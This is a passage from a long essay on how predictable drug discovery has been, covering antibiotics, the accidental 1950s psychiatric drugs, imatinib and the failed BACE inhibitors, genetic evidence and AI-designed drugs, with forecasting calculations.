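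The choice of targets was also a problem. Hopkins and colleagues point out that many successful antibiotics act on several proteins at once. Penicillin and its relatives must block at least two of a family of proteins that build the cell wall, but losing any one of several proteins in that family does not harm the bacterium. A search for single essential genes would therefore have missed the proteins that penicillin acts on. Such a search also favoured targets where one mutation can make the bacterium resistant.

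Shaw warned that even when a compound both blocked the enzyme and killed the bacterium, the killing often came from an unrelated toxic effect. In those cases, chemists could make the compound bind the enzyme more tightly without making it a better antibiotic.

Scannell and colleagues compare the few hundred dyes Domagk tested with the roughly ten million compounds in later libraries, and argue that he did better because his test was better. To illustrate, they assume that results in his mice had a correlation of 0.8 with real usefulness, and results in the later screens 0.2. By the formula for imperfect tests, the top scorer among 200 candidates would then be 2.2 standard deviations above average in usefulness, and the top scorer among ten million only about 1.1. Nobody measured either correlation, so the calculation shows only that the explanation could be correct.

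The comparison is also a little unfair. It sets one celebrated success against a whole industry's failures, and Domagk was targeting Gram-positive bacteria when doctors had almost nothing to treat them with. Scannell and colleagues reply that companies found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s with tests Domagk would have recognised. They also argue that poor chemistry doesn't fully explain the industry's failures, because Domagk's own choice of chemicals was very limited.

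A recent attempt to go back to screening on living bacteria suggests that the isolated enzyme was not the whole problem. The newsletter *48,015 → 0* (Rex and Bradford, 2024) describes how GARDP, a non-profit antibiotic developer, screened 48,015 compounds on whole cells of two highly resistant Gram-negative species. The researchers had picked four-fifths of the compounds by new rules for what gets into such bacteria and stays there. They confirmed two hits and obtained no leads. However, these bacteria were among the hardest they could have chosen, and 48,015 compounds is a small number by industry standards.

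A GSK collection of about 1.7 million compounds gave many hits in whole-cell tests against *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. But *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* puts forward an existing antibiotic from that campaign. Jackson and colleagues consider it possible that researchers have already found all the antibacterial molecules that can be made into drugs. A bad test probably explains most of what went wrong after 1995, but a shortage of undiscovered molecules of this kind may be why better tests have not yet restored the earlier yields.

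### Forecasts from 1935, 1955 and 1995

A careful forecaster in each of these years could have extended the record up to that point. The table shows how accurate the four kinds of forecast would have been.

| Year | Whether | When | How large | Which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Right | Right for Prontosil's relatives | Far too small | Wrong |
| 1955 | Right for about a decade | Right at first, then too soon | About right | Right about soil, but missed the quinolones |
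| 1995 | Wrong for the genomic screens | Wrong | Far too large | Wrong |

A forecaster in 1935 would have expected more synthetic drugs like Prontosil, and chemists soon made a family of them, the sulfa drugs. Penicillin was a much larger advance. Fleming had already published his observation in 1929, but few readers would have picked an unstable mould extract over the products of the chemical industry.

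By 1955 soil screening had been delivering a major new class every two years or so. That rate roughly held into the early 1960s, but after that, forecasts based on it were much too optimistic. Companies had the data to predict this slowdown. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much of a population remains unseen. The chance that the next find is new is roughly the number of kinds found exactly once, divided by the total number of finds. If a laboratory has found 1,000 active microbes and only 20 antibiotics have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next active microbe yields a new antibiotic is about 2%. An outsider who saw only the new drugs, not the repeats, could not have made that calculation.

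The 1995 forecast is the worst of the three, and bad luck is a poor explanation for its failure. At the rate So and colleagues give for other diseases, one drug per 24 screens, GSK's 70 campaigns should have yielded about three drugs, with a 5% chance of none. The forecaster wrongly assumed that a method which worked on human proteins would work as well on bacteria. Scannell and colleagues recommend running drugs of known value through a new test to see whether it picks them out, which might have caught the mistake. For example, a company could have checked whether its procedure would have selected the targets of penicillin.

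New classes did reach patients after 1995, but they came from other research. Linezolid and daptomycin represent the two new classes that So and colleagues count in the three decades before 2011, and both drugs treat only Gram-positive infections. According to a review cited by Rex and Bradford, the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline is the only antibiotic approved since 2000 that came from a screen.

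Timing is easier to predict once a good compound exists. Reck and colleagues say that tests in infected mice usually give an accurate idea of the dose patients will need. In the figures So and colleagues cite, about half of the anti-infective drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, after an average of 87 months in clinical development. The time before Phase 1 varies much more. Vallance describes a GSK programme that began in 1998 and dropped three compounds in turn over safety risks. In 2014 he judged that the programme had succeeded only against Gram-positive bacteria. In March 2025, 27 years after the programme began, the FDA approved its fourth compound, gepotidacin, for urinary tract infections, which are mostly caused by Gram-negative *E. coli*.

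### Antibiotics from machine learning

Machine learning can predict which compounds are worth testing. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 2,335 compounds on *E. coli* and found that about 5% stopped it from growing. They trained a neural network on the results, used it to rank some 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates, and tested the top 99. Of these, 51 worked, including halicin, a former candidate for treating diabetes, which also worked in infected mice. The researchers then ranked more than 107 million compounds by computer and tested 23, of which eight stopped bacteria from growing.

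The hit rate rose from 5% to 52%, which is a large gain, but the test measured only whether compounds stopped bacteria from growing in a dish, and compounds that do this had never been scarce. AMR.Solutions' *Chemicals vs. drugs (Part 1)* (2020) distinguishes such chemicals from drugs, and mentions that metal-containing compounds also have an unusually high hit rate in bench screening. Four years later, Rex and Bradford concluded that halicin lacked the other properties a medicine needs.

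Later systems design molecules that no library contains. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generated more than 36 million candidates by computer and made 24 of them, seven of which killed bacteria selectively. Two also reduced infections in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus*. These two got further than most of GSK's hits, after very few physical tests. They are about where penicillin was in 1940, and they still have to meet modern safety requirements.

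By the end of 2025, neither halicin nor these two compounds had entered human trials. Even if one of the two had started Phase 1 then and taken the average 87 months to reach the market, it would not arrive until 2033.

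## Psychiatric drugs: a cluster of accidents and a long gap

Unlike antibacterial researchers, who knew what effect they wanted, most of the people who found the first modern psychiatric drugs were looking for something else. Between 1949 and 1960, they found treatments for mania, psychosis, depression and anxiety. *The Impact of Psychopharmacology on Contemporary Psychiatry* (Baldessarini, 2014) notes that by the end of the 1950s doctors had at least one drug from every major class now in use, and that there has been little fundamental innovation since the early 1960s.

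### Six finds in twelve years

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that uric acid played a part in mania. He was injecting patients' urine into animals when a lithium salt seemed to make the injections less toxic, according to *The Curious History of Drug Discovery in Psychiatry* (Paul, 2021). When he tested lithium further, the animals became very calm. Cade took it himself to find a dose and then gave it to 19 patients. All ten who had mania improved remarkably, according to Psychiatric News. Nineteenth-century doctors had used lithium for gout and even mania, but later doctors had largely forgotten this.

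Chlorpromazine came out of a failed search for malaria drugs. *Antipsychotic drugs at 75* describes how chemists at the French company Rhône-Poulenc started from compounds used in the dye industry and found no antimalarial, though some of their products worked as antihistamines and made people drowsy. Henri Laborit, a navy surgeon, wanted such drugs to protect patients from the shock of surgery. Patients given chlorpromazine stayed conscious but lost interest in what was happening around them, and in February 1952 Laborit's team suggested that psychiatrists might have a use for it. Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker soon showed that it worked in psychotic patients when given alone.

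In the 1940s Frank Berger was looking for a chemical that would stop bacteria from destroying penicillin when he noticed that one candidate left mice limp and tranquil. He later helped develop a longer-acting relative, meprobamate, which became a popular treatment for anxiety. Iproniazid was a tuberculosis drug that Hoffmann-La Roche made from hydrazine, a rocket fuel left over from the war. Staff in sanatoria saw their patients' mood lift, and the American psychiatrist Nathan Kline tried the drug for depression.

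Roland Kuhn, a psychiatrist in Switzerland, wanted another antipsychotic, partly because chlorpromazine was expensive. The company Geigy sent him a compound later named imipramine. It did little for schizophrenia and left some patients badly agitated, but three people with psychotic depression improved within weeks. Kuhn gave it to 37 more depressed patients and presented the results in Zurich in 1957 to an audience of about 12.

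Chlordiazepoxide, the first benzodiazepine, came closest to being the product of an ordinary development project. Hoffmann-La Roche asked the chemist Leo Sternbach for a competitor to meprobamate. His first compounds were disappointing and his managers moved him to antibiotics, but he had one last compound tested. It strongly sedated laboratory and zoo animals and relaxed their muscles.

| Drug | First made, or first used as a medicine | Psychiatric finding in patients | Approximate lag |
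|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 19th century | 1949 | Over 50 years |
| Chlorpromazine | 1950 | 1952 | 2 years |
| Meprobamate | 1950 | 1954 | 4 years |
| Iproniazid | 1951 | 1957 | 6 years |
| Imipramine | 1948 | 1956 | 8 years |
| Chlordiazepoxide | 1955 | 1958 | 3 years |

Approval can come much later still. The FDA did not approve lithium, the first discovery in the cluster, until 1970, so a count based on American approvals would place it in the middle of the gap that followed the cluster.

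### How much was luck

*The role of serendipity in the discovery of the clinical effects* (López-Muñoz, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) collects contradictory views on how far chance explains these discoveries. Barry Blackwell credited serendipity with most or all of the important discoveries in biological psychiatry, while Dilip Jeste and colleagues denied that it explained the most important treatments. Deniker attributed chlorpromazine to progress in chemistry, but Jean Thuillier, from the same research team, attributed it to chance. Kuhn thought chance played a part in the discovery of imipramine but was not decisive, because someone still had to recognise an effect that nobody had seen before.

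Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "serendipity." López-Muñoz and his co-authors count any unsought discovery as serendipitous, however systematic the work that led to it. *Toward standardized usage of the word serendipity in the historiography of psychopharmacology* (Baumeister, Hawkins and López-Muñoz) applies that definition to 18 discoveries and finds that the most common pattern was a chance observation followed by a planned demonstration that the drug worked.

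Even so, it is hard to classify discoveries as planned or accidental. López-Muñoz and colleagues count chlordiazepoxide as planned, since Roche was looking for a tranquilliser and found one. They say the same of haloperidol, an antipsychotic that Paul Janssen's company found by making hundreds of related compounds and looking for those that blocked the effects of amphetamine. *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) lists both drugs as serendipitous. Accounts written after a success make classification harder, because they tend to hide how uncertain the developers had been. For this reason, *Making modafinil*, a study of a drug that went from possible sedative to stimulant, relies on patents and regulatory files from the time.

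For forecasting, a find counts as a surprise if no one was seeking the effect. Five of the six finds were surprises if the discovery of meprobamate began with Berger's work with mice, and four if it began with the drug itself. Kuhn's skill helps explain why he recognised an antidepressant, but it would not have helped anyone in 1955 predict that one was coming.

### Ten predicted, two found

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 1960 had projected the recent record forward. Six new classes in 12 years is a rate of 0.5 a year, which predicts ten more by the end of 1980. Under the Poisson formula for rare events, the chance of getting two or fewer is

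$$P(N \le 2) = e^{-10}\left(1 + 10 + \frac{10^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.003,$$

or about 0.3%.

About two such drugs arrived, valproate and carbamazepine. Both were epilepsy drugs, and doctors noticed their effect on mood while treating patients for seizures. Valproate had been an industrial solvent until 1963, when Georg Carraz, who was using it to dissolve other compounds, found that every solution containing it prevented seizures. Two French psychiatrists then saw that it also steadied their patients' moods. Doctors noticed a similar effect with carbamazepine around 1970.

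The full count depends on what qualifies as new. One reasonable standard is a drug for psychosis, mania, depression or anxiety that works mainly in a way no drug of the 1950s did. This excludes sleeping pills and the many later drugs that adjust serotonin, dopamine or norepinephrine, the chemical messengers on which most of the 1950s drugs act. Published histories and approval lists then give about seven new mechanisms from 1961 to 2024, those of valproate, carbamazepine, tianeptine (on sale in France from 1989), agomelatine (approved in Europe in 2009), esketamine and brexanolone (both 2019), and xanomeline–trospium (2024). At a rate of 0.5 a year, the expected number would be 32, and the chance of seven or fewer would be about one in nine million. If this count missed half of the real total, the chance would still be 0.03%.

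But the forecaster's rate came from an unusually productive period. Paul's timeline of psychiatric drugs has only two new arrivals between 1901 and 1948, barbital in 1903 and the amphetamines in the 1930s. Adding the six later finds gives eight in 60 years, which predicts 2.7 in the next 20 years and 8.5 by the end of 2024. Two and seven are then unremarkable. The problem moves to the 1950s, because at that long-run rate there was less than a 1% chance of six finds in those particular 12 years. (The chance of a cluster like it somewhere in the 60 years was higher.)

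A constant rate fits poorly partly because the discoveries were not independent. Chlorpromazine led companies to look for similar compounds, one of which was imipramine. Roche gave Sternbach his project because meprobamate had succeeded. A forecaster in 1960 could have seen these connections and doubted that the rate would last, but could not have used them to predict when the burst would end.

### Why the finds stopped

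New drugs kept coming during the gap. According to *Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy*, the FDA approved 49 new psychiatric compounds between 1996 and 2006, and 22 between 2007 and 2016. Most used old mechanisms, but someone tracking approvals in the 1990s would have thought the field was healthy.

One explanation is that the tests were poor at finding anything new. Researchers judge a compound by whether it changes the behaviour of a stressed or drugged rodent, and they trust the test because existing psychiatric drugs do well on it. *Finding new and better treatments for psychiatric disorders* (Paul and Potter, 2023) argues that such tests are therefore mainly suited to finding more drugs of the same kind. Paul and Potter know of few if any successful psychiatric drugs that came from the scores of targets researchers validated with these tests and with genetic methods. Trials in people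 are also noisy, because patients on placebo typically improve 60–80% as much as those on the drug.

Fluoxetine (Prozac) was rationally designed, but the design started from a mechanism that Kuhn's accident had revealed. Scientists already knew that imipramine blocks the reabsorption of serotonin by nerve cells, and in the early 1970s a team at Eli Lilly made 55 related compounds in search of one that did this selectively, with fewer side effects. Fluoxetine was the best of them. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (López-Muñoz, D'Ocón et al., 2025) classifies 18 of 20 newer antidepressants as products of design with no accident at any stage. Design made new drugs easier to foresee, largely because they resembled earlier ones. Most of the newer antidepressants still act on the same few chemical messengers, as do 11 of the 16 novel psychiatric drugs approved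 between 2013 and October 2024 (Healio, *Researchers stress need for clear, consistent standards in FDA review*, 2025).

Stricter rules might also explain the long gap. Robinson, in *Psychopharmacology*, notes that light regulation once let many new compounds move quickly from animals to patients. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a drug worked, so the timing fits. But the same rules apply to other fields that have done better. Havlik, Isaac and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation in Psychiatric Drug Development*, classify 32% of psychiatric approvals from 2012 to 2024 as first-in-class, compared with 46% in dermatology and 60% in cancer over similar periods. Their labels are debatable. They count gepirone as first-in-class although buspirone, an anxiety drug from 1986, works in much the same way, but they don't count suvorexant, the first sleeping pill to block the wakefulness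 signal orexin. Such errors probably can't explain so large a difference between psychiatry and cancer, and regulation alone cannot account for it.

Doctors may also have had fewer chances to notice the unexpected. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* argues that every fundamentally new departure began with clinical innovation, never with a formal research protocol. The psychiatrist Donald Klein blamed cost controls for removing the hospital environment in which chance observations happen, and Baldessarini describes pressure to see more patients per hour and ask fewer questions. This is testimony from experienced people, with no measurement of how much observation declined or how many discoveries were lost as a result. The claim about research protocols is also too strong, because the antipsychotic effect of xanomeline turned up in a placebo-controlled trial.

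Perhaps the easy discoveries had already been made. Chemists in the 1950s had a stock of synthetic compounds that hardly anyone had given to patients, and doctors could see an effect as strong as chlorpromazine's on the ward without a large trial. Havlik and colleagues add that new drugs must now outperform cheap older ones. But at least one easy discovery remained, which was ketamine's effect on depression. Doctors had used ketamine as an anaesthetic since 1970, and interest in its effect on depression dates from the 1970s, yet the first pilot study in depressed patients did not appear until 2000. López-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the delay to ketamine's reputation as a recreational drug.

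Weak tests are the best supported of these explanations. They explain why psychiatry has a poorer record than other fields and why so many designed drugs share mechanisms with older ones. The tests are weak because researchers know too little about what causes psychiatric illness to say what a good animal test should measure.

### Design and accident in the recent drugs

Esketamine, which the FDA approved in 2019 for depression that resists other treatments, came from an accidental discovery followed by deliberate refinement. Chemists made its parent drug, ketamine, in 1962 as an anaesthetic. Accounts differ on whether its effect on mood was first seen in people who took it illicitly (López-Muñoz and colleagues) or in patients with schizophrenia (Paul and Potter). Researchers later chose esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, because it binds more strongly to the receptor that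 ketamine blocks. Patients take it as a nasal spray.

Brexanolone, approved in the same month for postpartum depression, owed much more to theory. It is a formulation of allopregnanolone, which the body makes from a hormone. Allopregnanolone levels fall sharply after childbirth, and researchers had long suspected that this fall triggered the illness. Experiments in mice supported the idea. A small trial without a placebo then gave encouraging results, and larger trials confirmed them. Brexanolone required a 60-hour infusion, but a related pill, zuranolone, followed in 2023.

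Eli Lilly tested xanomeline in the 1990s to improve thinking in people with Alzheimer's disease. It helped a little, but in a large Phase 2 trial the investigators unexpectedly found that it considerably eased hallucinations and other psychotic symptoms, which were not a main outcome. A small placebo-controlled trial in schizophrenia was also positive, but side effects in the gut and elsewhere stopped development. Researchers later designed a combination with trospium, which barely enters the brain but blocks the receptors xanomeline activates elsewhere in the body. The FDA approved the combination in September 2024, some three decades after xanomeline was discovered.

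Paul led the company that developed xanomeline–trospium and sat on the board of brexanolone's maker, so he had reason to see both drugs as the start of a recovery. In 2023 Paul and Potter also named two successors they considered promising, with a clearer rationale. Emraclidine acts on only one of the receptor types that xanomeline stimulates, and aticaprant blocks an opioid receptor that affects the brain's response to reward. Emraclidine failed in two Phase 2 schizophrenia trials in November 2024. Four months later, Johnson & Johnson stopped its Phase 3 trials of aticaprant for depression because it was not effective enough.

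## Imatinib and the BACE inhibitors: what design made predictable

Emraclidine and aticaprant failed even though their developers knew which receptor each drug acted on. Leukaemia and Alzheimer's disease are fairer tests of rational design than psychiatric illnesses, whose causes are so obscure. In each, researchers had identified a protein that seemed to drive the disease, and chemists made drugs that blocked it. The leukaemia work led to imatinib, one of modern medicine's great successes, while the BACE inhibitors developed for Alzheimer's blocked their target but did not help patients.

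### From an abnormal chromosome to imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia (CML) is a cancer of blood-forming cells. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford found that patients' leukaemia cells had an unusually short chromosome 22, which seemed to have lost a piece. In 1973 Janet Rowley used a new method of staining chromosomes in bands and saw that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped ends. The swap joins two genes, BCR and ABL. *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation* dates the discovery of the fused gene to 1982, while other accounts give 1985. The dates probably differ because researchers first showed that ABL had moved and later found the product of the joined genes.

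That product is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins and so switches them on or off. The fused version is permanently overactive. By 1990 researchers had shown that the fused gene could by itself cause leukaemia in mice. Anyone could then predict that a drug that blocked the enzyme ought to treat CML, but few people thought such a drug was possible. Kinases all take their phosphate from the same molecule, ATP. According to *Does the pursuit of scientific excellence serve or hamper translational medical research*, scientists widely assumed that a drug aimed at the site where ATP binds would block many kinases and be toxic. In 1991 the structure of a related kinase strengthened that belief by showing that the parts that bind ATP are much the same across kinases.

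The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy tried anyway. Nick Lydon and Alex Matter led the work, with help from Brian Druker, an oncologist who thought CML was the ideal disease on which to test a kinase blocker. *From fatal disease to functional cure* reports that their starting compound came from screening thousands of compounds for blockers of a different enzyme, protein kinase C. Chemists then altered it in steps that *Past, present, and future of Bcr-Abl inhibitors* describes. One addition made the compound more active in cells. Another made it block tyrosine kinases, the family that includes the leukaemia enzyme, and a third removed its effect on protein kinase C. A fourth made it more soluble and easier for the body to absorb, but would also have created a structure that can cause mutations, so the chemists inserted a spacer. Imatinib was one of a handful they picked from hundreds of new compounds.

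In 1996, Druker reported that imatinib had stopped leukaemia cells from multiplying in his laboratory while sparing normal blood-forming cells. Researchers chose the drug's target rationally but found the molecule by screening and refining compounds, so *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* is only partly right to call it a landmark of rational design. Structural studies explained only afterwards why imatinib was so selective. It locks the enzyme in an inactive shape that few other kinases can take up in the same way.

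| Step | Date | Could someone have forecast it from the step before? |
|---|---|---|
| Short chromosome 22 | 1960 | Starting point |
| Swap between two chromosomes | 1973 | No, the piece appeared to be missing |
| Fused gene | 1982–85 | Roughly what, but not when |
| Fused gene shown to cause leukaemia in mice | 1990 | Yes, as a strong suspicion |
| Selective blocker | 1996 | Its value, yes, but most experts doubted it could exist |
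| Approval | 2001 | Yes, with ordinary doubts about safety |

The first trial began in June 1998 with patients whose disease had resisted interferon, the standard treatment, and the FDA approved the drug in May 2001. The whole process took 41 years, but going from a working compound to a medicine took only the last five. A forecaster in 1990 could have named the disease, the target and the kind of drug. The date depended on whether chemists would find a selective molecule, which still required search.

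### The BACE inhibitors

In Alzheimer's disease, fragments of a protein called amyloid beta build up in the brain. Two enzymes cut these fragments from a larger protein, and BACE1 makes the first cut. Some inherited mutations in the gene for the larger protein cause Alzheimer's unusually early, while a rare variant that makes the protein harder for BACE1 to cut appears to protect people. Blocking BACE1 therefore looked like a sound idea, and the reasoning was much like that for imatinib.

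The chemistry went well. Merck's chemists made verubecestat by modifying an earlier type of molecule, partly to bind the enzyme more tightly and partly to find structures that rivals had not patented. *Novel Anti-Alzheimer's Therapeutic Molecules Targeting Amyloid Precursor Protein Processing* reports that it lowered amyloid in monkeys' spinal fluid by 72% at one dose and 81% at a higher one. It also lowered amyloid in people in Phase 1 trials, which began in 2011. A rival compound, atabecestat, lowered amyloid by up to 95% in patients with early disease, according to *Clinical Trials in Alzheimer's Disease*.

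Merck began a large trial called EPOCH in 2012, without waiting for a separate Phase 2. *New treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 1,958 people with mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease took part: 653 took 12 mg a day, 652 took 40 mg and 653 took a placebo. Amyloid in the spinal fluid fell significantly in both treated groups. But they scored no better than the placebo group on memory, thinking and coping with daily life, and Merck stopped the trial five months early because it had no realistic chance of success. Falls, rashes, weight loss and suicidal thoughts were more common on the drug. Changes in hair colour were also more common. These came from blocking a related enzyme, BACE2, and had not been seen in the shorter Phase 1 trials.

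One possible explanation was that treatment had come too late. Merck was also running a trial called APECS, with 1,454 people at an earlier stage of the disease, but it stopped that one as well. *BACE1 Inhibitors for Alzheimer's Disease* links verubecestat to worsening cognition and a loss of brain volume. AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly tested another drug, lanabecestat, in the AMARANTH trial, which enrolled about 2,200 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease, all of whom had tested positive for amyloid. The companies stopped the trial in 2018 after finding no significant effect on decline. *Neuroprotection in neurodegenerations of the brain and eye* reports that patients in AMARANTH and a sister trial, DAYBREAK-ALZ, tolerated the drug well but that it did not slow their decline. Later analyses suggested a benefit in some of the milder AMARANTH patients, according to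 *Turning failure into success*. This is weak evidence, because if a failed trial is divided into enough groups, one will do better by chance.

In 2016 five BACE inhibitors were in clinical trials, and the review *Stepping closer to treating Alzheimer's disease patients with BACE1 inhibitor drugs* treated this as grounds for optimism. By the FDA's general figures, a drug entering Phase 2 has about a 9% chance of getting through Phases 2 and 3. At that rate, five independent candidates would have had nearly a 40% chance of at least one success. But these five all depended on the same idea about the disease, so their combined chance was not much better than that of a single drug, and none became a medicine.

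Amyloid does seem to matter somewhat. Lecanemab is an antibody that clears existing amyloid. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease* summarises a trial in which brain amyloid fell by 55 units over 18 months in people who took the drug and rose by about four in the placebo group. On an 18-point scale of impairment, the treated patients worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66. The benefit was real, but small for such a large change in amyloid. Perhaps clearing existing amyloid helps even though reducing new amyloid does not. Alternatively, the BACE inhibitors may have caused harm that cancelled out a small benefit, because BACE1 also cuts other proteins that nerve cells need.

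### The effect on the target and the effect on the patient

Merck predicted that verubecestat would lower amyloid and that patients would then decline more slowly. The first prediction concerned one enzyme and one reaction, and researchers could check it within weeks in animals and healthy volunteers. The second depended on whether amyloid was still driving the disease in people who already had symptoms, whether the brain could recover, and what else the enzyme does. No laboratory test covered all of these questions. Amyloid in spinal fluid was an excellent measure of the drug's biochemical effect, but it poorly predicted whether patients would decline more slowly.

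Druker's second prediction was much easier because the cells in his dish were the diseased cells themselves, a single overactive enzyme was driving them, and doctors could follow the response in ordinary blood tests. Imatinib's success is therefore weaker evidence about design in general than about diseases with one dominant cause. A forecaster who knows the mechanism still has to ask how many other things must go right for it to produce the outcome.

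### What human genetics adds

Lack of efficacy accounts for about half of drug failures and lack of safety for about a quarter, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*. Human genetics provides some evidence on both before anyone makes a drug. Some people inherit a version of a gene that makes a protein more or less active, and researchers can see which diseases those people get. This natural experiment shows the effects on whole people over a lifetime, but the genetic change is usually slight and starts before birth, while a drug acts strongly and starts later in life.

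*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. It counted a pairing as genetically supported if studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Supported pairings were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market. The newest estimate, 2.76, comes from *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100,000 genetic studies. If one programme in ten succeeds overall and about 7% have genetic support, a ratio of 2.76 means that roughly a quarter of the supported programmes succeed, compared with about 9% of the others. Most supported programmes would still fail, as the BACE inhibitors did despite the strong genetic evidence about the protein that BACE1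 cuts.

The benefit appears mostly in the later trials. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, repeated the earlier analysis and found that genetic support raised the chance of passing Phase 1 by only 8%, compared with 59% for passing Phase 2 and 26% for going from Phase 3 to approval. Phase 2 is where a drug first has to work in patients, so evidence about the disease should help most there. The size of the effect depends on the trial data, however. When Kostiuk and colleagues pooled several public trial registries instead of using one curated source, the overall ratio fell to 1.52, partly because the pooled data had a much higher baseline success rate.

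Genetic support is also better at ranking drugs already in development than at finding new ones. In Minikel and colleagues' example of type 2 diabetes, four of the 19 genes in which a single mutation can cause a related condition are targets of marketed drugs. Of the 217 genes that large population studies had linked to the disease before 2020, only one that lacked such single-mutation evidence became the target of a marketed drug. Most genetic support in their data was found after the drug programme had begun, so it could not have guided the original choice. When the genetic finding came first, it preceded the first trial by an average of 13 years and approval by an average of 21.

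More elaborate analysis has not yet improved the choice of target much. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* used trial outcomes for 445 diseases to compare methods for identifying the gene behind a genetic signal. Two sophisticated methods did no better than picking the gene nearest the signal. Tsepilov and colleagues found a more promising group of targets, with a success ratio of 4.8, in which the genetic variant alters the protein and the gene is linked to only a few areas of medicine. Programmes that companies had stopped for safety reasons more often targeted genes linked to many diseases.

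### Drugs designed with AI

AI can help choose a target, design a molecule for it, or both. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes a widely cited count by Jayatunga and colleagues, who reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Only 34 trial outcomes were available, and most claims about success rates come from them.

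| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (about 87%) | 40–65%, or 70% in the FDA's guide |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 40%, or 33% in the FDA's guide |

The Phase 1 result is probably not just luck. If the true rate were the FDA's 70%, there would be about a 4% chance of 21 or more successes in 24. The Phase 2 result, four successes in ten, could easily come from a true rate of 20% or 65%.

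More recent figures show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for small companies' programmes that used AI, well above the rate for similar programmes that did not. The two groups had about the same success rate in Phase 2, and too few programmes had finished Phase 3 to compare. The sample was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

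*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to AI being good at designing well-behaved molecules, which is most of what Phase 1 requires, but not yet at showing whether acting on the target will help patients. The Phase 1 advantage may also come partly from easier problems. In *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, critics point out that most of these programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where unpleasant surprises are less likely. Programmes that relied on AI for more of the biology have had some prominent failures. For example, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

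The first Phase 3 results for an AI-discovered drug came from trials of zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and Takeda ran the late-stage trials. In two of them, with 693 and 1,108 patients, about 70% of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. ChemXplore's *Takeda's Zasocitinib* reports 11–13% for placebo and about 30% for apremilast, an older pill. As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. It should decide on zasocitinib by mid-March 2027.

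Zasocitinib provides little evidence about whether AI can predict benefit to patients, because another company had already shown that its target was a good one. It blocks the protein TYK2, as does deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb launched for psoriasis in 2022. Zasocitinib is a better molecule for the same target. In a direct comparison, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% on the older drug. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes this to the new drug's greater selectivity and longer-lasting effect. She led the trial, so she is not a neutral judge, but the gap is large. The label "first AI-approved drug" is also disputed, and Nimbus's head of research has said he would not use it.

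So far, AI has helped chemists make better molecules, but there is no good evidence that it has made it easier to predict whether a drug will benefit patients. Similarly, the machine-learning antibiotics showed a large gain on an early test but have not been tested in people. A better molecule is still worth having. If AI raised only the Phase 1 success rate, from the FDA's 70% to 87%, a drug's overall chance of getting through all three phases would rise from about 6% to 8%. If it instead raised only the Phase 2 rate, from 33% to 50%, the overall chance would rise to nearly 10%.

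Rentosertib will be a harder test. Insilico Medicine used AI both to design the molecule and to choose its target, a protein called TNIK. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had previously linked TNIK to scarring of the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients with that disease, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short. A Phase 3 trial of about 320 patients began in China in September 2026, with the main results due around October 2029.

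## Counting how approved drugs were found

Imatinib and the BACE inhibitors are only two cases, and other examples could make almost any route to a medicine look typical. Several researchers have therefore classified whole sets of approved drugs by how people found each one. The share they credit to work on a known target ranges from 9% to 69%.

A first-in-class drug is the first approved drug to work through a given mechanism, and later drugs with the same mechanism are called followers. Target-based discovery means looking for compounds that act on a molecule researchers think drives a disease, as Merck did with BACE1. Phenotypic screening means testing compounds for an effect on cells, tissues or animals without assuming a molecular target, as Domagk did with his infected mice. Most pills contain small molecules, which chemists can make in a laboratory. Biologics are much larger products,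 usually antibodies or other proteins.

### Four counts of approved drugs

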